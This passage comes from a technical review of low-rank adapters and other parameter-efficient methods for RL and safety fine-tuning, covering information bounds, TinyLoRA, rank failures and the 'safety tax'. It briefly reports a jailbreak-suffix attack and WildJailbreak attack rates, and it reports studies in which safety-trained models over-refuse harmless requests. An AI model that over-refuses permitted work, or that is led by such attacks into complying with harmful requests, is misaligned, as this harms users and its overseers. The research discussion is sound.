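where $S$ is the gradient of the response's log probability and $\mathrm{Adv}$ is the advantage. Anyone could compute $S$ without knowing the reward, so everything the update reveals about the reward function $R$ comes through the advantage. If the advantage can take $B$ different values, then

$$I(G; R) \le H(\mathrm{Adv}) \le \log_2 B.$$

Here $I$ is the information that the update carries about the reward function, and $H$ is the entropy of the advantage, both in bits. A right-or-wrong reward gives about one bit per response, however long the response is.

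The MATH runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each, or 320,000 bits at one bit per response. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters. Other researchers had estimated from experiments that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter can hold about 6 million bits, nearly 19 times the amount required. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million responses, and Thinking Machines predict that a low-rank adapter could reproduce its results.

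The rewards carry less information than this count, because a predictable reward carries little. If a model already solves 90 percent of its problems, each reward carries about 0.47 bits, and if it solves none, the rewards carry no information.

An adapter with enough parameters can still fail, because a rank-1 change may not be able to produce the right behavior, or training may not find it. The attention-only adapters, for example, had as many parameters as the feed-forward adapters but learned less.

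The argument mostly carries over to preference rewards, though with less to spare. A reward model returns a graded score, so if the advantage has 256 distinguishable levels, each response can carry 8 bits, and the MATH runs would have provided up to 2.56 million bits. With 65,536 levels, the limit rises to 5.12 million, which barely fits. The finite set of labels used to train the reward model imposes a second limit. Ranking nine responses gives at most about 18.5 bits, so InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts contained no more than about 610,000 bits about what the labelers preferred. RL cannot extract more information about those preferences from the reward model, though it can also pick up the reward model's quirks, as happens in over-optimization. The KL penalty adds a number for every token, but that number describes the reference model, which the frozen weights already contain.

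In DPO, each preference pair has only one label, but the responses often come from other models, so the model being trained may also learn from their text, as in supervised training. The one-bit count should therefore be tested on DPO before it is applied there.

There is little direct evidence with learned rewards. Rank-1 adapters had mixed results in Google's comparison, but they covered only the attention matrices, so they did not meet one of the conditions above. A better test would repeat the sweep over ranks and learning rates with a preference reward model.

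### Thirteen parameters

Rank 1 is the smallest rank, but it still means millions of parameters, because $A$ and $B$ have to be as wide as the model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which removes this limit in four steps:

1. Factor each frozen weight matrix as $W \approx U\Sigma V^\top$, keeping only the $r$ directions in which it acts most strongly. The main experiments kept two.
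2. Place a small $r$ by $r$ matrix $R$ in the middle, so that $W' = W + U\Sigma R V^\top$. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, stops here and trains $R$.
3. Build $R$ from fixed random matrices $P_i$, and train only the weights $v_i$ on them:

$$R = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u.$$

4. Let several weight matrices share the same $v$. An 80-layer Llama model with seven adapted matrices per layer would otherwise need at least 560 trained numbers. With full sharing, it can have just one.

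Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO, choosing the best of seven learning rates for each number of trained parameters. Accuracy reached 91 percent with 13 parameters and 95 percent with 120. At 16 bits per parameter, everything the model learned in the 13-parameter run fit into 208 bits. The run used 7,500 problems, with four responses to each and three passes, so at one bit per response the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. This suggests that the task required far less than one bit per response.

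It is less clear how much the model learned. Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76 percent in the text, which makes the gain 15 points. But a table in the same paper lists 88.2 percent, a figure from another research group, which makes the gain about 3 points. The two groups may have used different prompts or answer checks. If so, part of the 15-point gain could be the model learning to present its answers in the expected form.

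On a wider set of six mathematics tests, the average score was 40.3 for the untrained model, 50.1 with 13 trained parameters, 53.2 with 196, and 55.2 with full fine-tuning. The scores for the untrained model and full fine-tuning also come from the other group, so the same caution applies.

Supervised training did much worse at these sizes. It reached 83 percent with 13 parameters and 84 percent with 120, and worked best with at least a million. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because a worked solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to fit the phrasing along with the arithmetic. In RL, features that earn rewards recur across the rewarded responses, while irrelevant ones average out.

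Thirteen parameters are too few to store a knowledge of arithmetic. Morris and colleagues think the knowledge may already be in the model, so that training only has to change its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. The results for other models fit this idea. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters, and Llama needed about ten times as many as Qwen. With fewer than five trained parameters, Llama barely improved. Qwen's pretraining data may also have included similar problems, in which case the 13-parameter result partly reflects that earlier training.

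This leaves open how much of the behavior wanted from preference training is already in the model. A polite tone or a habit of refusing dangerous requests may need very few trained parameters, while a preference for correct answers to questions the model cannot yet answer would presumably need more.

TinyLoRA also works outside mathematics. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applied it to Qwen3.5-4B in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The researchers first trained a teacher with an ordinary rank-64 adapter. A TinyLoRA student then wrote its own responses and learned from the teacher's token-by-token feedback. With its parameters also rounded to five levels, the student kept 84 to 97 percent of the teacher's accuracy. In mathematics, training the student this way earned about 10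 percent more reward during training than running RL on the tiny adapter directly, so the adapter could represent a better solution than RL had found in the same number of steps.

### Small adapters that failed

In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favorable conclusion about tiny adapters. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a check of the final answer. They trained a 1.5B reasoning model on about 17,400 mathematics problems using more than a dozen methods, and tested it on six benchmarks.

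The averages they published don't equal the plain means of the six scores, so the table gives both.

| Method | What training changes | Published average | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | nothing | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | all weights | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| DoRA | LoRA matrices, plus a separate size for each weight column | 46.6 | 40.6 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | $A$ and $B$ | 42.5 | 36.6 |
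| LoRA, rank 1 | $A$ and $B$ | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| VeRA | scaling vectors around frozen random matrices | 40.7 | 34.9 |
| IA³ | vectors that rescale hidden states | 22.3 | 16.4 |
| MiLoRA | $A$ and $B$, starting from the weakest directions of $W$ | 18.0 | 13.3 |
| PiSSA | $A$ and $B$, starting from the strongest directions of $W$ | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that RL needs a minimum number of trained parameters, and that rank 1 and VeRA fall below it. But by the plain mean, even rank 32 gained nothing over the untrained model, so the results can't show that the smaller adapters failed because of their size.

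The learning rate is again a plausible cause. All the methods used a rate of 0.00001, and the only other rates the researchers tested were lower. If that rate suited full fine-tuning, the best rate for LoRA would be about ten times higher by Thinking Machines' rule of thumb.

The number of trained parameters can't explain PiSSA's near-total failure, because PiSSA has as many as ordinary LoRA. Yin and colleagues argue that RL naturally changes a weight matrix outside its strongest directions, while PiSSA forces the changes into them. This can't fully explain the failure, because TinyLoRA also confines its changes to the strongest directions and worked well. MiLoRA starts from the weakest directions and failed too, which Yin and colleagues attribute to training pulling it back toward the strong ones. A simpler possible explanation is that PiSSA starts with large numbers in both $A$ and $B$,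 so a step of the same size changes their product more. A learning rate that was too low for ordinary LoRA may therefore have been too high for PiSSA.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* offers some evidence that the settings are to blame. In more than 3,000 experiments on language and image tasks, LoRA and its variants were more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting, and well-tuned LoRA matched or beat most of the variants. Yin and colleagues, by contrast, urge readers to "stop using LoRA for RLVR training" and recommend variants such as DoRA, but DoRA's lead over LoRA shrank to 0.2 points on a 7B model (55.0 to 54.8).

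### Too many parameters

An adapter can also fail by being too large. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 5,399 very hard mathematics problems. Accuracy was 79.3 percent at rank 1 and declined slowly to 73.1 percent at rank 64, then fell to 4.7 percent at rank 128 and 2.3 percent at rank 256. Full fine-tuning reached 77.3 percent, so rank 1 was again enough.

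Larger batches made the problem worse. Rank 64 worked with batches of 64 but scored only 8.7 percent with batches of 128, and a second random seed gave almost the same result. Training made a single pass over the data, so larger batches also meant fewer training steps. But the shorter training can't fully explain the failure, because rank 8 still reached 64.0 percent with batches of 128.

"Collapse" may be the wrong word for this, because the high-rank adapters never learned the task in the runs with batches of 256, for which Kazakov and Javat show the training curves. They stayed near zero throughout. Training was fragile because the models had to learn the answer format and the mathematics together, with no supervised stage beforehand. With a constant learning rate and batches of 64, every method failed, including full fine-tuning.

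Thinking Machines saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model and problems from the same collection. They tuned the learning rate for each setting, whereas Kazakov and Javat used one rate for every rank and acknowledge that tuning could change the rank at which collapse begins. Their result therefore suggests that raising the rank without adjusting anything else can be risky, but it does not establish a maximum rank for RL. Ordinary RLHF may also be less prone to collapse because it starts from a supervised model.

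The explanation has changed since the paper first appeared. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Structure Over Scale* attributes the failure to high-rank adapters finding degenerate ways to earn reward. It also reports that more structured adapters, including DoRA, consistently beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning. In the more careful November version, DoRA averaged 74.4 percent over three seeds (standard deviation 10.9 points) and full fine-tuning averaged 73.2 percent (7.6 points), so neither was clearly better.

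Kazakov and Javat also measured how many directions each trained adapter used. The rank-256 adapter, which failed, spread its changes over the equivalent of about 18 directions, and the rank-64 adapter, which worked, over about 14. Most of the extra capacity therefore went unused, and it is still unknown why high ranks failed.

### Rank and drift from the reference model

A small adapter might also partly replace the KL penalty by keeping the model close to the reference. In the LLaMA experiments described earlier, LoRA did well without the penalty, but Sun and colleagues lacked the resources for the matching run with full fine-tuning. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) includes such a run on a smaller model.

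They start with a proof for a network with a single layer. The KL divergence from the reference is at most roughly $\mu e^{\mu}$, where

$$\mu = \sqrt{rk}\,\big(\|B_0\|\,\|\Delta A\| + \|A_0\|\,\|\Delta B\|\big).$$

Here $k$ is the width of the input, $A_0$ and $B_0$ are the starting matrices, and $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$ are the changes made in training. The limit grows with the rank $r$, but this only weakly supports the idea, because the factor $\sqrt{r}$ comes from an unnecessarily loose inequality. The standard bound on how far a matrix can stretch a vector would remove that factor. The proof also allows $B$ to start with random numbers, while LoRA normally starts it at zero.

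Rottman and colleagues trained three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K for 300 steps, at ranks from 4 to 128. The KL divergence rose with rank and was about ten times as high at ranks of 64 and above as at 16 and below. Accuracy barely depended on rank or the KL penalty. Dropping the penalty cut average training time by 5 to 11 percent, depending on the model.

Under full fine-tuning, the 1B model's reward fell to zero without the penalty and ended at 3.0 with it. With the rank-16 adapter, the reward ended just below 4.0 in both cases, and the KL divergence stayed at least ten times lower than under full fine-tuning.

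Both methods again used the same learning rate, which weakens what looks like good evidence that a low rank can replace the penalty. Full fine-tuning usually needs a much lower rate than LoRA, so it may have drifted and failed because its steps were too large.

The adapters may also have stayed close to the reference model because they learned so little. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored between 75.6 and 77.6 percent on GSM8K after adapter training. Morris and colleagues list 76.0 percent for the same model before training and 80.9 percent after training just 16 parameters. The two groups may have tested the model differently, but if training left accuracy unchanged, the results are not evidence that the adapters can improve a model without drifting. Rottman and colleagues ran each setting only once and call their results exploratory.

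### Changing hidden states instead of weights

Some methods leave the weight matrices alone and change the hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. The simplest adds a fixed steering vector $v$ to a hidden state $h$:

$$h' = h + cv,$$

where $c$ sets the strength. A common way to find $v$ is to run the model on two sets of texts, such as polite and rude replies, and subtract one average hidden state from the other. It can also be trained. In a model whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, a steering vector for one layer has 4,096 parameters.

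Like a steering vector, a rank-1 LoRA adapter adds one fixed direction to a layer's output, but the amount it adds depends on the input instead of staying constant.

Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) makes the change depend on the hidden state too. Its low-rank form is

$$h' = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh).$$

The matrix $R$ has $r$ rows, which pick out $r$ directions in the hidden state. $Rh$ is the state's current position along those directions, and $Wh + b$ is a new position that training has learned. The formula replaces the old position with the new one and leaves every other direction as it was. (The $W$ and $R$ here are small trained matrices, unrelated to those in the LoRA and TinyLoRA formulas.)

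These methods have a mixed record. The 2025 benchmark AxBench measures how well different methods make Gemma 2 models include a chosen concept in their answers. Prompting did best, fine-tuning came second, and simple steering vectors were far behind. However, including a chosen concept is a much narrower goal than giving answers people prefer.

IA³, from the table above, multiplies each entry of certain hidden states by a trained number. In tests by Yin and colleagues, training this way made the model much worse. The small parameter count alone doesn't explain this, because training only the model's normalization layers, which also rescale hidden states, raised the published average slightly, from 40.5 to 41.8.

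A method with a similar-sounding name belongs to a different family. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, describe a "neuron" that is not part of the language model at all. It is a running total that decides when a small safety-trained model should influence the large model's next token. At each token, the method measures the disagreement between the large model's probabilities $p_b$ and the small model's $p_e$, and adds it to the total:

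$$I_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\|p_b - p_e\|_1, \qquad v \leftarrow \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{\tau}\right)v + I_t.$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how quickly old disagreements fade. When $v$ reaches a threshold, the method picks the next token using

$$\tilde p = p_b + \alpha(p_e - p_b)$$

and resets the total. Before writing anything, the large model rates the risk of the prompt, which sets $\alpha$ to 0.9 for risky prompts and 0.1 for others. The neuron itself has no trained parameters, but the small model has about a billion, so the method is much larger than its title suggests.

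The gate did work well on Vicuna 7B, a model with weak safety training. One attack adds a string of text, found by automated search, that makes the model comply with harmful requests. The attack succeeded 96 percent of the time against the undefended model, 40 percent when the prompt included a reminder to behave responsibly, and 4 percent with the gate. Accuracy on GSM8K was 21.5 percent with no defense, 17.8 percent with the gate, and 11.4 percent with the reminder.

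Both defenses made over-refusal worse. On harmless requests written to look dangerous, the undefended model scored 79.2 percent for responding properly, compared with 65.0 with the gate and 63.9 with the reminder. On Qwen3 8B, which was already hard to attack, the gate lowered this score from 60.0 to 45.1 percent. Shen and colleagues' main comparison did not include a version of the large model fine-tuned for safety, so it doesn't show whether training the large model would have avoided the drop.

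## Safety training with adapters and what it does to other abilities

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can make it worse at mathematics, science and programming. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured and named this loss in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Later studies found that training with a LoRA adapter avoids most of it. The adapter's advantage looks real for supervised training on example refusals, but some of it probably comes from poor learning rates and data in the full fine-tuning runs.

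### How large the tax is

Huang and colleagues started from s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on an instruction-tuned Qwen model. They fully fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses from one of two datasets. Every response in DirectRefusal has the same short thought ("I should not answer this question!") followed by a refusal, while those in SafeChain contain long reasoning before the answer. The table shows average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

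| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model much less safe. DirectRefusal fixed that but lowered accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions.

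Some of the drop in scores comes from over-refusal rather than a loss of reasoning ability. DirectRefusal trains the model to stop after one short thought, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) note in *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* that their fully fine-tuned models often refused ordinary programming problems.

### Refusal as a change in few directions

Xue and Mirzasoleiman's case for adapters rests on earlier evidence that one or a few directions in a model's hidden states or weights control refusal. If so, refusal training needs only a low-rank change, and anything beyond that risks damaging other abilities. They measured how many directions full fine-tuning actually changes using the stable rank of the weight change $\Delta W$:

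$$\frac{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}{\|\Delta W\|_2^2}.$$

The numerator adds up the squared strengths of all the directions in the change, and the denominator is the squared strength of the strongest one. A change spread evenly over n directions therefore has a stable rank of n. In most layers of a 14B model, full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal produced stable ranks of about 40 to 100.

Two other findings fit the idea that refusal takes little new learning. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* reports that reasoning training hides a model's safety behavior without removing it, and that adapters on a few layers can restore it. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) needed only ten examples to get a reasoning model to refuse effectively.

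To test the hypothesis, Xue and Mirzasoleiman took 7B, 8B and 14B models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs and trained them on DirectRefusal, using either full fine-tuning for 5 epochs or LoRA for 10. They measured safety on StrongREJECT, a set of 310 requests that violate typical usage policies, and on BeaverTails, the source of Huang and colleagues' harmful questions. They measured reasoning on AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), and HumanEval and MBPP (programming).

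Full fine-tuning made the models safe but less accurate, while a rank-1 adapter on the feed-forward (MLP) layers made them nearly as safe with little or no loss of accuracy. Xue and Mirzasoleiman show these results in plots. The only difference they quantify is in safety at 7B, where the adapter scored about 0.03 below full fine-tuning on a scale from 0 to 1. The 7B adapter's best checkpoints matched or beat the original model's accuracy. The 14B adapter was about as safe as full fine-tuning and slightly less accurate than the original model.

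Reasoning accuracy fell slightly as the 14B adapter's rank rose from 1 to 8, and fell further by rank 64. Safety also fell between ranks 4 and 64. Adding adapters to the attention layers made little difference. Adapting only the "up" projection, the matrix that widens the hidden state inside each feed-forward layer, worked as well as adapting the whole layer, and better on the programming tests. The middle layers mattered more than the early or late ones.

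The study's main weakness is that it used a learning rate of 0.00005 for both methods. Full fine-tuning usually needs a much lower rate than LoRA (see the previous section), so full fine-tuning may have done more damage here than necessary. Huang and colleagues used the same rate. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also left out jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training), and their results give little information about over-refusal beyond its effect on benchmark scores. They expect their results to carry over to reinforcement learning but did not test this.

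### What spare rank does in theory

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also offer a mathematical reason why too high a rank could do harm. They consider a linear model with weights $W$. In each task, the useful part of the input lies in some subspace $V$, and everything outside it is noise. The expected loss is

$$L(W) = s^2\|P_V(W-\Theta)\|_F^2 + \sigma^2\|P_{V^\perp}W\|_F^2.$$

$\Theta$ is the ideal set of weights for the task, and $s$ and $\sigma$ are the strengths of the signal and the noise. The two $P$'s project onto $V$ and onto the directions perpendicular to it. The first term penalizes wrong responses to the signal, and the second penalizes any response to noise.

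Now suppose that reasoning and refusal use perpendicular subspaces. During refusal training, the weights that handle reasoning respond only to noise, so removing them lowers the training loss. Full fine-tuning eventually removes them all, and the model then reasons no better than one whose weights are all zero. $C$ denotes the reasoning loss at that point.

A rank-$r$ adapter can't remove everything. If refusal needs rank $r_s$ and its signal is strong enough, the best adapter spends $r_s$ directions on refusal and uses the rest to erase the strongest reasoning directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman prove that the reasoning loss is then at most about

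$$C\,\frac{r-r_s}{d},$$

where $d$ is the stable rank of the reasoning weights. For example, if refusal needs rank 1 and $d$ is 100, a rank-1 adapter costs almost nothing, a rank-11 adapter costs up to 10 percent of $C$, and a rank-64 adapter up to 63 percent.

This assumes that training runs until the loss stops falling, but real safety training often stops after a few passes over a small dataset. In the same linear model, gradient descent learns refusal at a rate proportional to $s^2$ and erases reasoning at a rate proportional to $\sigma^2$. If the noise is a tenth as strong as the signal, erasing is 100 times slower. The reasoning weights would then have shrunk by only 5 percent when refusal came within 1 percent of its target. By this argument, full fine-tuning could avoid most of the harm to reasoning by stopping early.

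The advantage also disappeared when Xue and Mirzasoleiman started from an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, instead of a reasoning model. This could mean adapters help only when the model has fragile reasoning skills to protect. However, this result comes from one small model, and another group found a clear advantage on larger instruction-tuned models.

### An adapter as a safety patch

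*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. LoRA used only safety data, about 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses. Full fine-tuning used the same data, either alone or mixed with 12,000 general questions and GPT-4's answers from the OpenOrca collection. LoRA also had a learning rate ten times as high (0.00001 against 0.000001), which makes the comparison fairer.

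The table shows the results of supervised training on two of the models. The WildJailbreak score is the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better. MT-Bench scores conversation from 1 to 10, MMLU tests knowledge, and MATH-500 tests mathematics.

| Training | WildJailbreak | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5 7B**, original | 40.1% | 7.65 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.1% | 6.64 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
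| Full, mixed data | 16.3% | 6.80 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.8% | 7.64 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B**, original | 18.3% | 7.43 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.1% | 6.06 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| Full, mixed data | 15.3% | 7.10 | 63.4 | 42.0 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.5% | 7.31 | 53.5 | 45.6 |

The Llama result is the strongest evidence for adapters, because LoRA stopped nearly as many attacks as full fine-tuning and kept almost all of the model's other abilities. With Qwen, full fine-tuning on safety data alone stopped more attacks than LoRA, so part of LoRA's advantage there may come from changing the model's behavior less. LoRA also lowered some scores on other models, by 3.5 points on MMLU for Mistral 7B and 3.8 points on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5 14B.

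Lost knowledge alone can't explain Llama's MMLU score of 9.3, because guessing on a test with four options per question would score about 25. The scoring checks whether the response starts with the correct letter, so a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Mou and colleagues read the responses and found that the fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless requests. They did not report a separate over-refusal rate, so it's unclear how much the adapter reduced the problem.

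LoRA and full fine-tuning gave closer results under DPO, which resembles RLHF more than supervised refusal training does. On Qwen2.5 7B, about 30 percent of attacks succeeded after either LoRA with safety data or full fine-tuning with mixed data. LoRA kept slightly more mathematical ability (71.6 against 69.2), and MMLU scores were nearly the same. On Llama, fewer attacks succeeded with LoRA (11.2 percent) than with full fine-tuning (21.2 percent), and MMLU scores were similar. Mou and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

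They also found that the best rank depends on the model. Very low ranks tended to reduce general ability more, very high ranks weakened the safety gain, and the 14B model did best at rank 16. So rank 1, which worked for Xue and Mirzasoleiman, may not work for every model or dataset.

### How much better data would help

Mixing in general data did not remove the trade-off between safety and other abilities in these experiments. As Mou and colleagues increased the share of OpenOrca examples, the models kept more of their abilities but became less safe. Other general datasets produced the same trade-off. But GPT-4 wrote the answers in the OpenOrca examples, so training on them may itself have weakened abilities the models already had. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, scored only one point higher on MATH-500 after training on mixed data than after training on safety data alone.

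Xie and colleagues tested a related idea, that refusal data hurt reasoning because they don't read like the trained model's own writing. They had the model rewrite each example's reasoning and refusal in its own words, keeping the original whenever a rewrite ran too long or commented on the task. They then trained s1.1-7B on the result, mostly with full fine-tuning. Average reasoning accuracy was 57.8 percent before safety training, 18.5 percent after training on the original DirectRefusal data, and 48.7 percent after training on the rewritten version. Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy, while the average safety score fell only from 99.5 to 96.3 percent. The gain was much smaller on STAR-1, a more carefully reasoned safety dataset, where accuracy rose from 40.7 to 44.1 percent.

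Better data could therefore remove much, but probably not all, of the adapter's advantage over full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal. Testing this directly would require training with both methods on both versions of the data, with a tuned learning rate for each. The result also suggests that RLHF may harm other abilities less than supervised refusal training does, because in RLHF the model learns from responses it generated itself and the KL penalty discourages drift.

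Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, combined safety, reasoning and harmless requests in reinforcement learning with GRPO. They compute one gradient for safety, $g_s$, and one for reasoning, $g_r$. When the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, they remove the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s,g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r.$$

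For a small enough step, the corrected safety update does not reduce the reasoning reward. In reported tests on models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, the correction improved safety and reduced over-refusal with no loss of general reasoning. It protects only abilities that the reasoning data cover. The correction would also work with an adapter's gradients, so developers could combine the two approaches.

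### Does LoRA avoid the directions that matter?

Mou and colleagues think LoRA preserves other abilities because its changes to the weights are nearly perpendicular to the model's main directions. For each weight matrix, they compared the eight strongest input directions of the original weights with those of the change. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), the largest overlap was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, but it shifted the hidden states less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks.

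Some of this low overlap probably comes from LoRA's random initialization. The input directions of $BA$ come from the rows of $A$, which start out random. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically overlap by only about 0.016, so an adapter would show little overlap if training barely changed $A$. Initialization can't be the full explanation, though, because adapters trained on finance and programming data overlapped more than the safety adapter.

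Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried reducing the overlap directly. Penalizing it during training made no significant difference, and removing it afterward gave small, inconsistent gains. If overlap were the main cause of the tax, these changes should have helped more.

Research on forgetting outside safety training also complicates the explanation. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* cites work by Shuttleworth and colleagues on a small language model, where LoRA caused forgetting by adding new directions nearly perpendicular to the original ones. It also cites a finding by Biderman and colleagues that adapters of rank 16 and 64 learned less than full fine-tuning on code and mathematics. The title of their paper, *LoRA learns less and forgets less*, suggests a simpler explanation for some of the results above. Adapters may disturb other abilities less partly because they learn less of the new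 task. Refusal may suit adapters well because it requires little learning.

### Prompt-safety classification and the learning rate

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* shows how much the learning rate can affect such comparisons. The task is to label prompts as safe or unsafe, which is simpler than answering them. The researchers trained a 400-million-parameter model with 15 random seeds per method, and decided in advance to call the methods equivalent if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference between them lay within 2 points of zero.

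At learning rates taken from earlier work, full fine-tuning scored 84.63 percent and LoRA 82.57. The interval for the difference was 1.17 to 2.95 points, so the equivalence test was inconclusive. The researchers then tried six rates for each method on separate validation data. Both methods did best at a quarter of their original rate, so LoRA's rate was still ten times full fine-tuning's. With the new rates, LoRA scored 84.45 percent and full fine-tuning 84.07, and the interval (from 0.75 points in LoRA's favor to zero) met the test for equivalence. Full fine-tuning's lead in the earlier discussion of reward models came from the original rates. The researchers repeated the search only for this model, an encoder, and not for the matching decoder, the type of model that generates text.

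Classifiers with equal accuracy on ordinary prompts can still differ in over-refusal. At the original rates, the trained classifiers flagged 27 to 66 percent of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, while an untrained 8B model prompted for a verdict flagged 2 to 3 percent. LoRA flagged more of these prompts than full fine-tuning in three of four comparisons, by 8 to 20 points. These differences are weak evidence against LoRA because over-refusal varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 13 to 18 points for some classifiers.

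## A small proxy that accepts or rejects each token

Proxy-RLHF trains a small network, the proxy, that can reject the large model's tokens. It leaves the large model unchanged, whereas an adapter changes how that model computes its next token. Zhu and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 and report that it matches full RLHF while training less than 1 percent as many parameters. Their evidence is one experiment on a 7B model from 2023, and no independent group appears to have repeated it on a newer one. A related method, in which a small language model adjusts the large model's probabilities, has somewhat better support.

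### Offering tokens in order

Proxy-RLHF writes each token in a short loop:

1. The large model ranks the candidate tokens by probability and offers the likeliest one.
2. The proxy reads the large model's hidden state, which takes in the text so far and the offered token, and accepts or rejects the token.
3. If the proxy accepts, the token joins the response and the loop starts again at the next position.
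4. If the proxy rejects, the token leaves the pool for that position and the large model offers the next likeliest one.

A reward model scores the finished response, and reinforcement learning makes the proxy's decisions more or less likely depending on the score. The proxy has only two layers, which is enough because the hidden states already contain the large model's representation of the text.

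The proxy's decisions are probabilistic, and they replace the large model's own probabilities. Suppose the large model offers tokens A, B and C in that order, and the proxy has to accept C if it gets that far:

| Token | Large model's probability | Chance of rejection if offered | Chance of being chosen | Formula in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
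| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

B is chosen when the proxy rejects A and accepts B, which has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. C is chosen when the proxy rejects both A and B, which has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The large model's probabilities affect only the order in which the proxy considers the tokens. If they were 0.46, 0.44 and 0.05, the same decisions by the proxy would give the same result.

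The formula that Zhu and colleagues print for these chances multiplies the rejection probabilities of all the higher-ranked tokens but leaves out the probability of accepting the token itself. In the example it gives 1.00, 0.90 and 0.18, which are the chances of *offering* each token to the proxy. They add up to 2.08, the average number of tokens the proxy considers at this position, whereas the chances of choosing each token can't add up to more than 1. The omission looks like a slip in the write-up, since the procedure itself includes the acceptance. *Token-level Accept or Reject* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, includes the missing factor.

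Suitable rejection probabilities can produce any distribution over the pool, so a proxy could reproduce RLHF's target distribution, but it would have to learn the large model's probabilities as well as the correction for reward. It also starts far from the reference model, whereas a new LoRA adapter starts out identical to it. An untrained proxy that accepts half the time picks the most likely token half the time and the next one a quarter of the time, whatever probabilities the large model gave them.

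### The threshold that forces acceptance

A proxy like this can easily end up choosing tokens that make no sense. Zhu and colleagues therefore trim the pool in advance, keeping only the likeliest tokens, and add a threshold $p_t$. The proxy must accept the offered token when

$$\frac{1}{|T'|}\sum_{t \in T'} p(t) \le p_t,$$

where $T'$ is the set of tokens still in the pool. In other words, it must accept once the average probability of the remaining tokens is low enough. With a threshold of 0.1, the averages in the example are about 0.32 when the large model offers A, 0.18 when it offers B and 0.05 when it offers C. The proxy may reject A and B but must accept C.

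Without trimming, the proxy could never have rejected anything. In the paper's notation the pool starts as the whole vocabulary, but LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so their average probability is about 0.00003, which is below every threshold the researchers tried.

The threshold had a much larger effect on the reward than the amount of training did:

| Threshold | Average reward after 500 training prompts | After all 36,000 |
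|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −10.14 | −9.99 |
| 0.01 | −7.09 | −6.72 |
| 0.001 | −3.93 | −3.18 |
| 0.0001 | −3.46 | −2.92 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the proxy learns quickly from little data, but some of the gain might come simply from allowing less likely tokens. They don't report a control in which the proxy rejects tokens at random, which would measure this effect.

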